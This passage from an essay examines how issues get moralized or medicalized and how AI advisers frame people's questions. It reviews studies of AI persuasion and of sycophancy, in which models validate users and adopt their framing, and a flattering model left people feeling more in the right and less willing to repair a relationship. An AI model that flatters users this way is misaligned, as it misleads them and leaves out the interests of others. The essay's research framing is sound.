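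The reversal was incomplete. The association kept a narrower diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation until 1987, and Conrad calls the 1973 vote "at least a symbolic demedicalization", adding that the AIDS epidemic later brought homosexuality partly back under medical attention. The vote also didn't decide which category should replace the medical one, so an adviser who dropped it still had to choose among legal, religious and private ones. Most American states still had laws against sodomy, and the Supreme Court didn't strike down the last of them until 2003. For thirty years, a psychiatrist could consider a relationship healthy while Texas law treated it as criminal, a bishop considered it sinful, and the couple considered it a private matter.

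The people affected also wanted different things. Many problem drinkers campaigned for their diagnosis because they wanted help to stop drinking. Gay activists had no wish to stop being gay, so they campaigned against theirs. According to Conrad, a small group of Vietnam veterans worked with psychiatrists to establish post-traumatic stress disorder, a diagnosis that attributed their suffering to the war rather than to their own backgrounds. So an adviser should probably find out whether someone sees their condition as a problem before offering a diagnosis.

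### Smoking and the bystander

Medical findings helped make smoking a moral issue. Smoking is Rozin's main contemporary example of moralization, but its history is longer than his account might suggest, because Americans had already moralized cigarettes once. Around 1900, campaigners such as Lucy Page Gaston attacked them for corrupting boys, and more than a dozen states banned their sale. The last of those bans ended in 1927. By then soldiers had come home from the First World War with the habit, and for several decades smoking was mostly a matter of taste.

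In 1950, British and American researchers linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused it in men. These findings gave smokers a reason to stop, but mainly for their own good, and a man who risks his own lungs can say it is his own business. That reply became weaker in the 1980s, when evidence emerged that smoking also harmed people who hadn't chosen the risk. Takeshi Hirayama reported in 1981 that non-smoking Japanese women married to heavy smokers had more lung cancer than those married to non-smokers, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke could make healthy non-smokers ill.

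The timing fits the studies in which harm to others made people moralize an act, but other things were changing too. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% in 1990, so smokers became a smaller minority and easier to condemn. Tobacco companies' long denial of the evidence also made people angry, though more at the companies than at smokers.

Conrad uses the word "healthicization" for turning health into a moral matter. People explain a disease by the patient's behaviour, such as when they put a heart attack down to butter and too little exercise, and the patient then seems responsible for it. Medicalization, by contrast, means giving a medical explanation for something people had treated as a social or moral problem.

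### Whether governments should moralize health

Health language can moralize partly because the word "healthy" both describes and praises. In *Should governments moralize health?*, Kraaijeveld (2025) calls health a thick concept for this reason. He defines moralizing health as giving it "a moral quality or direction", a definition that leaves open whether doing so is right. He also thinks many health choices have a real moral side because they can harm other people.

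Kraaijeveld's answer to the question in his title depends on what a government praises or condemns. He considers it unacceptable to condemn people or their behaviour, as he thinks Justin Trudeau did when he suggested during the pandemic that the unvaccinated were often misogynistic and racist. He considers praise merely undesirable, but thinks it easily turns into blame. A government that says good people get vaccinated implies that unvaccinated people are not good. He is most willing to accept positive messages about a healthy society, on four conditions. Governments shouldn't single anyone out, shouldn't overdo the message or overstate the moral case, should make sure that everyone can do what they ask, and should have robust evidence that the message will work without causing harm.

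The third condition is easy to overlook. A campaign that makes fresh food a moral duty is insulting to families who can't afford it, and an assistant could insult a school with a tiny budget in the same way by saying it has a moral duty to serve its pupils salmon.

Kraaijeveld's fourth condition is harder to apply fairly. He says non-moral messages are ultimately more persuasive, but in Kodapanakkal's experiments moral and practical arguments persuaded people about equally. He also doesn't ask for the same evidence from a government that keeps quiet about harm to others, although silence has effects too. He accepts that a government may tell people a vaccine protects others if it does, but he objects to overstating this for flu vaccines, which he says are not very good at preventing transmission.

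An assistant can't easily follow his advice to speak only about society. It usually talks to one person about that person's own choice, so almost any moral remark it makes about health will be about that person's behaviour. It can at least tell a parent who smokes indoors what the smoke does to the baby without judging them as a parent.

### Less blame and less hope

Defenders of medicalization say that it replaces blame with compassion and encourages people to seek help. Cohen, whose lecture notes are critical of psychiatry, objected in 2010 that there was very little evidence on this claim, and that the existing evidence suggested the public viewed people with psychiatric labels as negatively as before. *The "side effects" of medicalization*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Erlend Kvaale, Nick Haslam and William Gottdiener, partly addressed his objection.

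A meta-analysis combined 28 experiments on biological and genetic explanations of psychological problems. In a typical experiment, some participants read that a person's problem came from genes or brain chemistry, and others read a different explanation or none. The number of participants ranged from 1,207 to 3,469, depending on the outcome measured.

| Outcome | Effect of a biological explanation (standard deviations) |
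|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 0.26 |
| Belief that the person is dangerous | 0.20 (possibly due to publication bias) |
| Wish to keep a distance | No reliable effect |

The biological explanation has modest effects on blame and pessimism. If the answers follow bell curves and we pair a random reader of that explanation with a random participant in the comparison group, the reader would blame the person more in about 41% of pairs and be more pessimistic in about 57%.

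People may become pessimistic because they think of genes as fixed. That could do harm if it makes patients or their families give up. But a degree of pessimism may be accurate for some conditions, and the experiments don't show in which cases it was. They also don't compare medical language with moral language. They test biological explanations, but an account can be medical in Conrad's sense without mentioning genes, as when a psychologist traces someone's drinking to a violent childhood.

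Most of these participants were judging someone else, whereas many people who consult an adviser are asking about themselves. Joshua Kemp, James Lickel and Brett Deacon (2014) tested the second case by giving people who had been through depression a fake biological test and telling some of them that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression. Those people became more pessimistic about recovering and more inclined to trust drugs over psychotherapy, but they didn't blame themselves any less. If that result holds generally, an assistant that tells an unhappy user "it's just your brain chemistry" may make the user less hopeful without easing their guilt.

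### From duties to boundaries

People also use words from therapy to describe conflicts in which nobody is ill. Zola quotes the sociologist Philip Rieff's claim that the hospital was succeeding the church and parliament as the "archetypal institution of Western culture". In *The Triumph of the Therapeutic* (1966), Rieff argued that people had once judged their lives by commitments they shared with a community, but under Freud's influence were coming to judge their lives by their own sense of well-being.

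Eva Illouz's *Saving the Modern Soul* (2008) focuses more on explaining the change than on regretting it. She traces therapeutic ideas from the clinic into American companies, marriage guidance, self-help books and talk shows, and argues that they spread because people found them useful. They gave managers and couples a calm way to discuss anger. In her account, therapeutic language makes people responsible for their own psychological well-being while removing the idea of moral fault.

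Suppose Daniel's mother is recovering from a hip operation and wants him to drive over every evening. He is exhausted, and asks an assistant, "What do I owe her?" To answer this as a moral question, the assistant would discuss how much help she needs, what she has done for him, what he promised, and whether his sister will have to go if he doesn't. It might instead give a therapeutic answer, turning his question into "What are my boundaries?" and discussing his tiredness, his guilt and how to say no kindly.

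The moral and therapeutic answers might both recommend two evenings a week, but his guilt has a different role in each. In the moral answer, it may be a sign that he has neglected his mother, and he should find out whether he has. In the therapeutic answer, it is a feeling to manage, which he can do without learning anything about how she gets to the bathroom at night.

Talk of boundaries is not always an escape from morality. Families have often told daughters in particular that they owe unlimited care, and a woman whose father beat her may have heard all her life that she is a bad child for staying away. An assistant that tells her she may refuse to see him relieves her of blame she never deserved. It is also making a moral judgment, because a boundary is a claim about what other people may demand. The word "boundary" expresses her rights well but duties much less well, so it is more useful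 to her than to Daniel, who may have duties.

People can also use therapeutic words to accuse each other. Haslam argued in 2016 that psychologists' concepts of harm, such as trauma, abuse and bullying, had spread to milder cases, a trend he called concept creep. When Daniel's friends call his mother's request "toxic", they are condemning her in language that sounds like a diagnosis, which she would find harder to answer than a charge of selfishness.

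### Therapeutic language in assistants' answers

Assistants seem to favour this language, as *Recognition Without Authorization* found for relationship advice. In a 2025 preprint on what they call social sycophancy, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eight models' answers to requests for personal advice with answers written by people. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the question in 90%, compared with 60% for people.

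An assistant can tell Daniel that his tiredness is understandable and then ask who is looking after his mother, so validating his feelings doesn't necessarily mean treating his question as a therapeutic one. The figure for framing may matter more, because it suggests that models often keep the user's category. A user who asks about boundaries will probably get an answer about boundaries. But Daniel asked about a debt, and neither study establishes how often an assistant would turn his question into one about his feelings.

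Researchers could test this by writing two versions of each conflict with the same facts, one framed around what the user owes and the other around what the user needs. They could then count how often the answers mention the other person's needs, any promises, and anyone else who would have to step in. They would also need cases like that of the woman whose father beat her, because a model that always reminded users of their duties would score well on Daniel's question but seriously harm her.

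## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

If Daniel asks what he owes his mother and an assistant treats this as a question about his tiredness, he may not accept the change. He could take the practical advice and still think he has a duty to her. Several research teams have tested how far people follow AI advisers. Most measured whether people accepted the adviser's verdict, which is easier to measure than whether they accepted its classification of the question as moral or non-moral.

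### Following personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, tested whether a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain would follow ordinary personal advice from AI (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the model's advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed its advice about hobbies.

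The 16-point gap is more informative than the 75.6%, because some people would have seen a doctor or rewritten their CV anyway, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, people said they followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. They were slightly more likely to follow it when the model had personal information about them (77.7% against 73.6%). Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than the control group's.

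If Daniel visited two evenings a week as advised, the trial would count him as having followed the advice, whatever kind of question he thought he was answering. In half of the advice groups, the model's instructions drew on methods from psychological therapy, and people in those groups followed the advice no more often than people in the other half. It would be useful to know whether people who got the therapy-based advice came to describe their problems in more therapeutic terms.

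### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Early research on AI moral advice used the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent but still influenced people, more than they realized. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed and few people face such a choice.

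*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, which recommended either the selfish or the altruistic choice. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher. People who read the selfish advice gave answers that were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale, regardless of who had supposedly written it.

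In the second study, 490 people judged a dilemma, asked an AI adviser for help with other problems, and then saw its advice on the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the adviser to give useless help with the other problems. It told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. The useless adviser's advice on the dilemma still changed people's answers about as much as the same advice from the sensible one. In a third study, a recommendation without reasons was as persuasive as one with good reasons, though absurd reasons may have made a recommendation less persuasive.

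If people don't need reasons to accept a recommendation, whether the reasons are moral or financial may not matter much to their verdict. But the reasons could still affect what they think the decision is about, and the laptop experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the recommendation itself. The selfish advice was that "financially, it makes sense to maximize the value of your asset", while the altruistic advice was based on keeping a promise. Someone who decided to sell online may have accepted the recommendation, started to see the sale as a financial matter, or both. To find out which, the researchers would also need to test advice to sell to the uncle because it saves the trouble of posting the laptop, and advice to sell online because the seller owes the extra $100 to a sister.

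The effect of such advice also depends on the models' biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but in moral dilemmas they had a stronger preference for inaction. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" recommended the opposite action. A school cook might therefore be told "no" both to "Should I keep the cheap chicken?" and to "Should I take the cheap chicken off the menu?"

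Cheung and colleagues measured bias in the models' answers but not how it affects people, because they didn't give the answers to anyone as advice. Experiments by Landes and colleagues make it plausible that biased advice would influence people, at least for a few minutes.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral subjects. When the persuasive chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for a more lenient view, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8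 two weeks later.

The study was small, and the way it chose which side the chatbot argued is also a problem. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. But people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even without a chatbot. Ratings in the control condition started near the middle of the scale, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing. They also say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, though the ratings didn't change significantly after the first session.

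The starting average of 3.2 suggests that most of these participants already saw something wrong with the acts, and that the chatbot changed how wrong they thought the acts were. A rise from the lowest point of the scale, "not immoral at all", could mean that someone has started to see an act as a moral matter.

### Advisers that try to persuade

People usually choose to ask for advice, whereas in some of the largest trials researchers instructed an AI system to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy issue by text with either a human or one of several models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, without being told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

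The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues. They raised agreement with the policy by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. The AI advantage disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The models' normal replies were much longer and contained far more factual claims. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

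In the fourth study, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

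These results show what a company could achieve if it told its assistant to persuade people of something. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that a school asks for a menu, because that assistant has not been told to persuade anyone. But if people respond to the number of claims they read, whether the assistant treats the question as moral could still influence their decision, by determining whether they read mostly about prices or mostly about chicken welfare.

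### Advisers that don't try to persuade

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from advisers who were not instructed to persuade. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

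The average donation was £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences weren't statistically significant, although participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The trial had only about 140 decision-makers in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

The model's behaviour may explain why it had so little influence. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, nearly the same as the human advisers' average. It seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. An assistant that raises animal welfare in a laboratory test might similarly drop the subject after a few messages from a cook who only wants to talk about prices.

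### Flattery and the other person

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on advice that obscures a moral question. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read an AI reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with Reddit. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had adjusted either to flatter them or not to. Participants in both experiments then said how far they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

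| Change with flattering advice (seven-point scales) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Maier and colleagues object that, to measure how often models flatter, Cheng and colleagues compared them with people on Reddit, who tend to be argumentative. That objection doesn't affect the comparison in the table, since both groups received AI replies.

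A further analysis suggests how a moral question might go unnoticed. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective, much as a therapeutic answer to Daniel might leave out his mother's needs.

But the experiments don't show that people stopped seeing their conflicts as moral ones, since feeling more in the right is itself a moral judgment. The flattering replies both cleared the user of blame and said less about the other person, so either difference could have reduced the willingness to apologize. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing two flattering replies, only one of which describes the other person's side.

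The trial also had no group without advice, so its results don't show whether the flattering model made people less willing to apologize or the other model made them more willing. An apology also isn't always the right outcome, since some people with real conflicts of their own had presumably done nothing wrong. The researchers asked about intentions immediately after the advice, so it isn't clear how many participants later apologized.

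### What the trials measured

| Trial | People | AI adviser | Comparison | Outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | GPT-4o | Chat about hobbies | Saying they had followed the advice | After 2–3 weeks |
| Landes and colleagues, second study | 490 | GPT-4o | Selfish or altruistic advice | View of what someone should do | At once |
| Teng and colleagues | 53 | Chatbot with instructions to change ratings | Chat on non-moral subjects | Rating of how immoral an act is | At once and after 2 weeks |
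| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 | Models from four companies | Human persuaders, neutral chat | Policy views, donations | At once and after 4.5–10 months |
| Maier and colleagues | 572 | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser, no advice | Division of £97 | At once |
| Cheng and colleagues, own conflicts | 800 | Flattering model | Non-flattering model | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair | At once |

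All these outcomes are verdicts, intentions or actions. None of them measures what kind of question people thought they were facing.

### A trial that changes only the category

No published trial seems to have varied only whether an AI adviser's answer was framed as moral or non-moral. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) used moral and economic wordings of questions about subjects such as green energy, but asked language models instead of people. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) describes an experiment that kept an economic recommendation the same and varied whether its source also took a stance on a social issue. The stance tells people something new about the source but doesn't present the economic question as a moral one. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (2020) reviews games in which a label such as "taking" or "not giving" changes how people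 divide money, but those games have no adviser. Kodapanakkal's experiments came closest, but people wrote the messages, the moral and practical versions contained different facts, and the researchers measured the effects immediately.

The missing trial could recruit people who buy chicken for their household and have them ask an assistant whether to switch to a higher-welfare kind. Every answer would give the same facts about price, taste and how the birds live, and would recommend buying the higher-welfare chicken but less often. Only the wording would differ:

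- **Ethical:** the question is whether the saving justifies the way the birds live.
- **Economic:** the question is whether the better chicken is worth the extra money.
- **Personal:** the question is what suits you and your household.

A fourth group would get no advice. Before the trial, separate readers should check that the three answers recommend the switch equally strongly, because otherwise the strength of the recommendation would vary along with the category.

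The researchers would measure moral conviction with Skitka's questions. They could measure willingness to trade by offering real vouchers and recording how large a discount each person would need to go back to the cheap chicken, and who would refuse any discount. A month later, they would ask whether participants had raised the subject with anyone else.

Asking people how far their view rests on right and wrong might suggest to them that the matter is a moral one. The researchers should therefore start the follow-up with an open question about what people have discussed recently, and wait until the end of the month to ask half of each group about moral conviction.

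The number of people each group needs depends on d, the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The usual formula is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For two small effects, the formula gives:

d = 0.2: 15.7 / 0.04 ≈ 390 people per group

d = 0.15: 15.7 / 0.0225 ≈ 700 people per group

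By the same formula, researchers using groups of 140, as in the donation trial, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 or more. With 700 people per group, they could also detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who raise the subject with someone else. If a tenth of participants dropped out during the month, the researchers would need to start with about 780 per group, or 3,100 in all. Comparing every pair of answers, with a correction for the extra tests, would require about a third more participants.

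Even 700 people per group might be too few if the effect fades quickly. Suppose the assistant's answers had the same immediate effect on moral conviction as the messages in Kodapanakkal's second experiment, about 0.4 standard deviations. The trial could reliably detect the effect after a month only if more than a third of it remained. If only 14% remained, as with the AI systems' effect on policy views after five to ten months, each group would need about 5,000 people.

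The trial would test only wording, but assistants may influence people more through the facts they leave out. A fifth group could get the economic answer without the sentences about how the birds live. If, a month later, this group were less likely to mention the birds to anyone than the group that read the full economic answer, the omission would be the likely cause.

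## Arguments about how an adviser should choose the category

A trial could show what happens when an assistant treats a question about cheap chicken as a matter of ethics, cost or personal choice, but not which of these the assistant ought to choose. The right choice depends on what an adviser owes to the person asking, to the people and animals affected by the answer, and to a society where many others ask the same assistant.

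Suppose again that a school asks an assistant for the cheapest possible week of canteen lunches with meat. The assistant could follow any of five rules.

| Rule | What the school gets |
|---|---|
| Keep the asker's category | The cheapest menu, with a price per portion |
| Mention the moral consideration once, then answer | The same menu, plus a sentence on how the cheapest chickens live and what a better grade would cost |
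| Set out rival categories | The choice described as a matter of cost, of nutrition and of animal welfare, with a menu for each |
| Ask which matters | A question before any menu: is price the only concern? |
| Follow society's current classification | Whatever most people nearby would expect, perhaps allergies and religious diets but not the chickens |

### What the cook already knows

The best argument for keeping the school's category is that the school understands its own affairs. OpenAI gives a similar example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI says the model should write the plan, and that asking the user to justify the company ethically first would be a violation.

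The tobacco example is persuasive mainly because anyone who starts a tobacco company already knows that smoking kills, whereas a cook may not know how the cheapest chickens live. A reminder is mildly paternalistic if the school has thought about the chickens and decided to buy them anyway, but if it has never thought about them, it hasn't made a decision for the assistant to respect.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) reviews philosophers' designs for AI systems that help people with moral problems. Some would decide for the user, whose own moral abilities might then decline from disuse. Others would apply principles the user supplies, which Galatolo and colleagues think could turn the system into an echo chamber. They prefer a Socratic design, which supplies moral considerations and reasoning and leaves the decision to the user. All these designs assume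 that the user has brought a moral problem, whereas the school asked about catering. The worry about echo chambers still applies, because an assistant that always keeps the asker's category can help a school act on its existing priorities but can't help it notice new ones.

Mentioning the chickens once avoids this problem and leaves the menu to the school. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people tire of an assistant's moral comments, but a cook who reads the same sentence above forty menus a year will probably start skipping it. The assistant should therefore make the comment once per school, if it can remember, rather than once per menu. It still decides which moral question the school hears about, since it could mention the chickens, the slaughterhouse workers, the climate or the poorer pupils.

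An assistant that presents rival ways to categorise a question has less need to choose between them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for giving a spectrum of reasonable answers, because training a model to converge on one answer may favour some perspectives and exclude others. The approach is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time, so the spectrum may leave out a concern that few people share yet.

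Presenting rival categories makes answers longer and can make a settled question look open. When researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, it answered 69% of questions about universal human rights with a survey of viewpoints. Rival categories would be more useful to a council debating its food policy than to a cook placing an order for Monday.

Asking the cook which concerns matter may be less respectful than it sounds, because the cook can skip a comment but has to answer a question. "Does animal welfare matter to you?" raises the moral issue as plainly as a comment would. "Is there anything besides price?" is more open, but a cook who has never thought about the chickens' welfare will say no. A question is most useful when the answer would change the menu a great deal and the school couldn't easily reverse the order.

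### Setting moral views aside

An assistant that sticks to cost and nutrition could claim support from the philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) observes that people in free societies reach conflicting but reasonable views about religion and morality. He thinks that when they debate fundamental political questions, they should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He calls this public reason. People may also argue from their religion or their whole moral philosophy, provided they add public reasons in due course.

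Applying Rawls's idea of public reason to an assistant's conversation about canteen chicken would be a stretch. Rawls applied it to judges, officials and candidates for office when they discuss constitutional essentials and basic justice. He said it doesn't apply to the ordinary culture of civil society or to media of any kind, and the canteen conversation is much closer to those. The idea fits better when an assistant drafts a minister's speech on voting rights, because the minister has the duty Rawls describes. Rawls also doesn't support an assistant that treats Catholicism as a private view and utilitarianism as common sense, since he excludes both as comprehensive moral doctrines.

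The idea that someone should deliberately ignore relevant reasons needs some defense, even when it applies only to officials. Thompson observes in *Public Reason and Precluded Reasons* that doing so seems more like a vice than a virtue.

Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism* under the same title, objects that whether people can reasonably set a grave moral question aside depends partly on its answer. His main example is the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted national policy to stay neutral on slavery and let each territory decide. Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong with slavery could say he didn't care how the vote went. Douglas's neutrality was reasonable only if slavery wasn't the evil Lincoln thought it was.

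Sandel adds that Rawls can condemn slavery by appealing to ideas of equal citizenship in today's political culture, but the American political culture of 1858 arguably accommodated slavery. The Constitution counted three-fifths of a state's slaves towards its seats in Congress, and the Supreme Court had recently ruled that Black Americans weren't citizens.

Following society's current classification makes an assistant predictable and keeps the company's own opinions out of the answer, but it also biases the assistant towards the status quo, which is a serious problem. By 1858 Americans were at least arguing about slavery as a moral question. A century earlier, when relatively few white colonists did so, an assistant following this rule might have treated a question about the price of a slave as purely a question about price. An assistant could still use current opinion as evidence of what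 people are likely to care about, as long as it recognizes that other things can matter too.

In a 2006 exchange with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Sandel applied the objection to the claim that abortion is a private choice, since calling it private already takes a position on the fetus. Nagel replied that a devout Catholic could think abortion wrong and still oppose a ban, because the state shouldn't use its collective power to impose a highly personal or religious value on people who reject it. He accepted that this argument might not persuade someone who really believes abortion is as bad as killing a child.

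Nagel's argument is about coercion. A law binds everyone, but a school can ignore an assistant's remark about chickens. The argument therefore gives the assistant a good reason not to impose a vegan menu on the school, but almost no reason to keep quiet about the chickens. Nagel himself wants people to argue publicly and forcefully about the moral status of the fetus.

### Degrees of neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be fully neutral on political questions. A position halfway between left and right is still a position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Stating a fact can also sound like approval. If someone asks how much of the budget schools should get and a model answers that they currently get 30%, the user may take 30% as the recommendation. Similarly, a school that asks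 what chicken to buy and is told what other schools buy could take that as a recommendation.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. For example, an assistant that plans every menu on price will promote cheap chicken, even if it doesn't aim to.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it, all with drawbacks. For example, a model can refuse to answer, which is safe and clear but doesn't help the user. It can present every reasonable view, which is fair but may overload people or give weak views the same standing as strong ones. It can mirror each user's views, which gives users control but may reinforce their biases. The researchers mostly judged these benefits and drawbacks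 rather than measuring them.

One of the eight techniques is to label an answer's bias, much as OpenAI wants a model that compares job offers to state its assumptions. A note that the menu is based only on price would work well for a school that has already thought about welfare. A cook who hasn't thought about welfare would learn from the note that the menu leaves something out, but wouldn't learn that the missing consideration is welfare.

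### Who decides what is contested

Most of these rules require someone to decide which moral questions are open. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that aligning AI with morality requires some procedure for telling legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. People disagree about that distinction in the case of meat, where a farmer may see different diets as legitimate pluralism while an animal campaigner sees preventable harm. If the assistant asks reasonable people to settle it, someone first has to decide who is reasonable, and Fisher and colleagues point out that Rawls left the word vague on purpose. Galatolo and colleagues similarly argue that a system has to reject some user-supplied principles, such as maximizing suffering, and that deciding which to reject requires a moral stance.

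Critics of public reason raise a version of this regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, they say the idea defeats itself because not everyone could reasonably accept the demand that rules be acceptable to everyone. Some defenders reply that the demand needn't pass its own test, because it is only a condition on using power and coerces nobody. Others think it does pass, but they risk counting as reasonable only people who already agree with it.

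Critics of public reason also list the treatment of animals among the questions it may be unable to answer. Defenders suggest that when public reason gives no answer, people should look for mutual accommodation, postpone the decision or even draw lots before relying on private convictions. A canteen can accommodate both sides fairly easily by serving two dishes, at least if somebody has raised the question.

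The regress shows that every rule for choosing the category rests on a judgment that isn't neutral, but it doesn't follow that all rules are equally biased, or that an assistant must settle the ethics of eating meat before it can mention a chicken's welfare. The assistant needs only a fair chance that the point matters to justify adding one sentence about it.

### Needless comments and missed stakes

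How large that chance has to be depends on two kinds of error. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 requests, and 100 of them carry a moral stake that the asker has missed. The assistant catches 80% of these and wrongly comments on 10% of the other 900. (All the figures here are invented.)

| | Assistant comments | Assistant says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Asker missed a real stake (100) | 80 useful comments | 20 missed stakes |
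| No such stake (900) | 90 needless comments | 810 plain answers |

An assistant that is right 89% of the time makes more needless comments than useful ones, because requests without a missed stake are far more common. Users could fairly complain that it moralizes too much, while people affected by the 20 answers that left out a needed comment could complain that it moralizes too little.

Let p be the probability that a request carries a real stake the asker has missed. Let C_needless be the cost of a needless comment and C_missed the cost of saying nothing about a real stake. The expected cost of each choice is:

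Speaking: (1 − p) × C_needless

Silence: p × C_missed

Speaking is better when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × C_needless < p × C_missed

which rearranges to:

p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

If failing to mention a moral stake is four times as bad as making a needless comment, the assistant should comment whenever the probability that the question has a moral stake is above 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should comment only when that probability is above 50%.

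In the example, 80 of the 170 requests the assistant comments on carry a real stake, or 47%, so its comments are worthwhile if a missed stake is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless comment. Of the 830 requests it leaves alone, 20 carry a stake, or 2.4%. Commenting on those too would be worthwhile only if a missed stake were more than about 40 times as bad. Between those two ratios, the assistant does better than one that always comments or one that never does.

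Fatigue raises the threshold. Suppose users take in only a share h of the assistant's comments. Speaking then prevents only that share of the harm, and the rule becomes:

p > C_needless / (C_needless + h × C_missed)

If missing a moral stake is still four times as bad as commenting needlessly, but users ignore half the comments, the probability of a moral stake above which the adviser should comment rises from 20% to 33%. Each needless comment may also lower h, the share of comments that users heed, so a needless remark about salad dressing can make a user more likely to ignore a comment about the treatment of chickens the following week.

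The cook puts up with a needless moral comment, but when the assistant misses a moral stake, the chickens, the pupils or a farm worker may suffer. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings will hear a lot about needless comments and very little about missed stakes, so it will probably set the threshold for treating a question as moral too high.

The regress also applies to these figures, because somebody has to decide which 100 requests carry a real stake. Suppose 50 of the 90 needless comments were about animals. A person who thinks animals matter morally would count 130 useful comments and 40 needless ones from the same assistant, and might find more missed stakes among its silent answers. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it does allow for doubt. Someone who thinks there is only a 30% chance that a chicken's suffering matters could still want the comment if missing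 a real stake would be bad enough.

### The same blind spot for everyone

The calculation so far treats each request separately. In a public debate, it also matters whether anyone notices the stake, because one parent who raises it at a meeting can make everyone else consider it.

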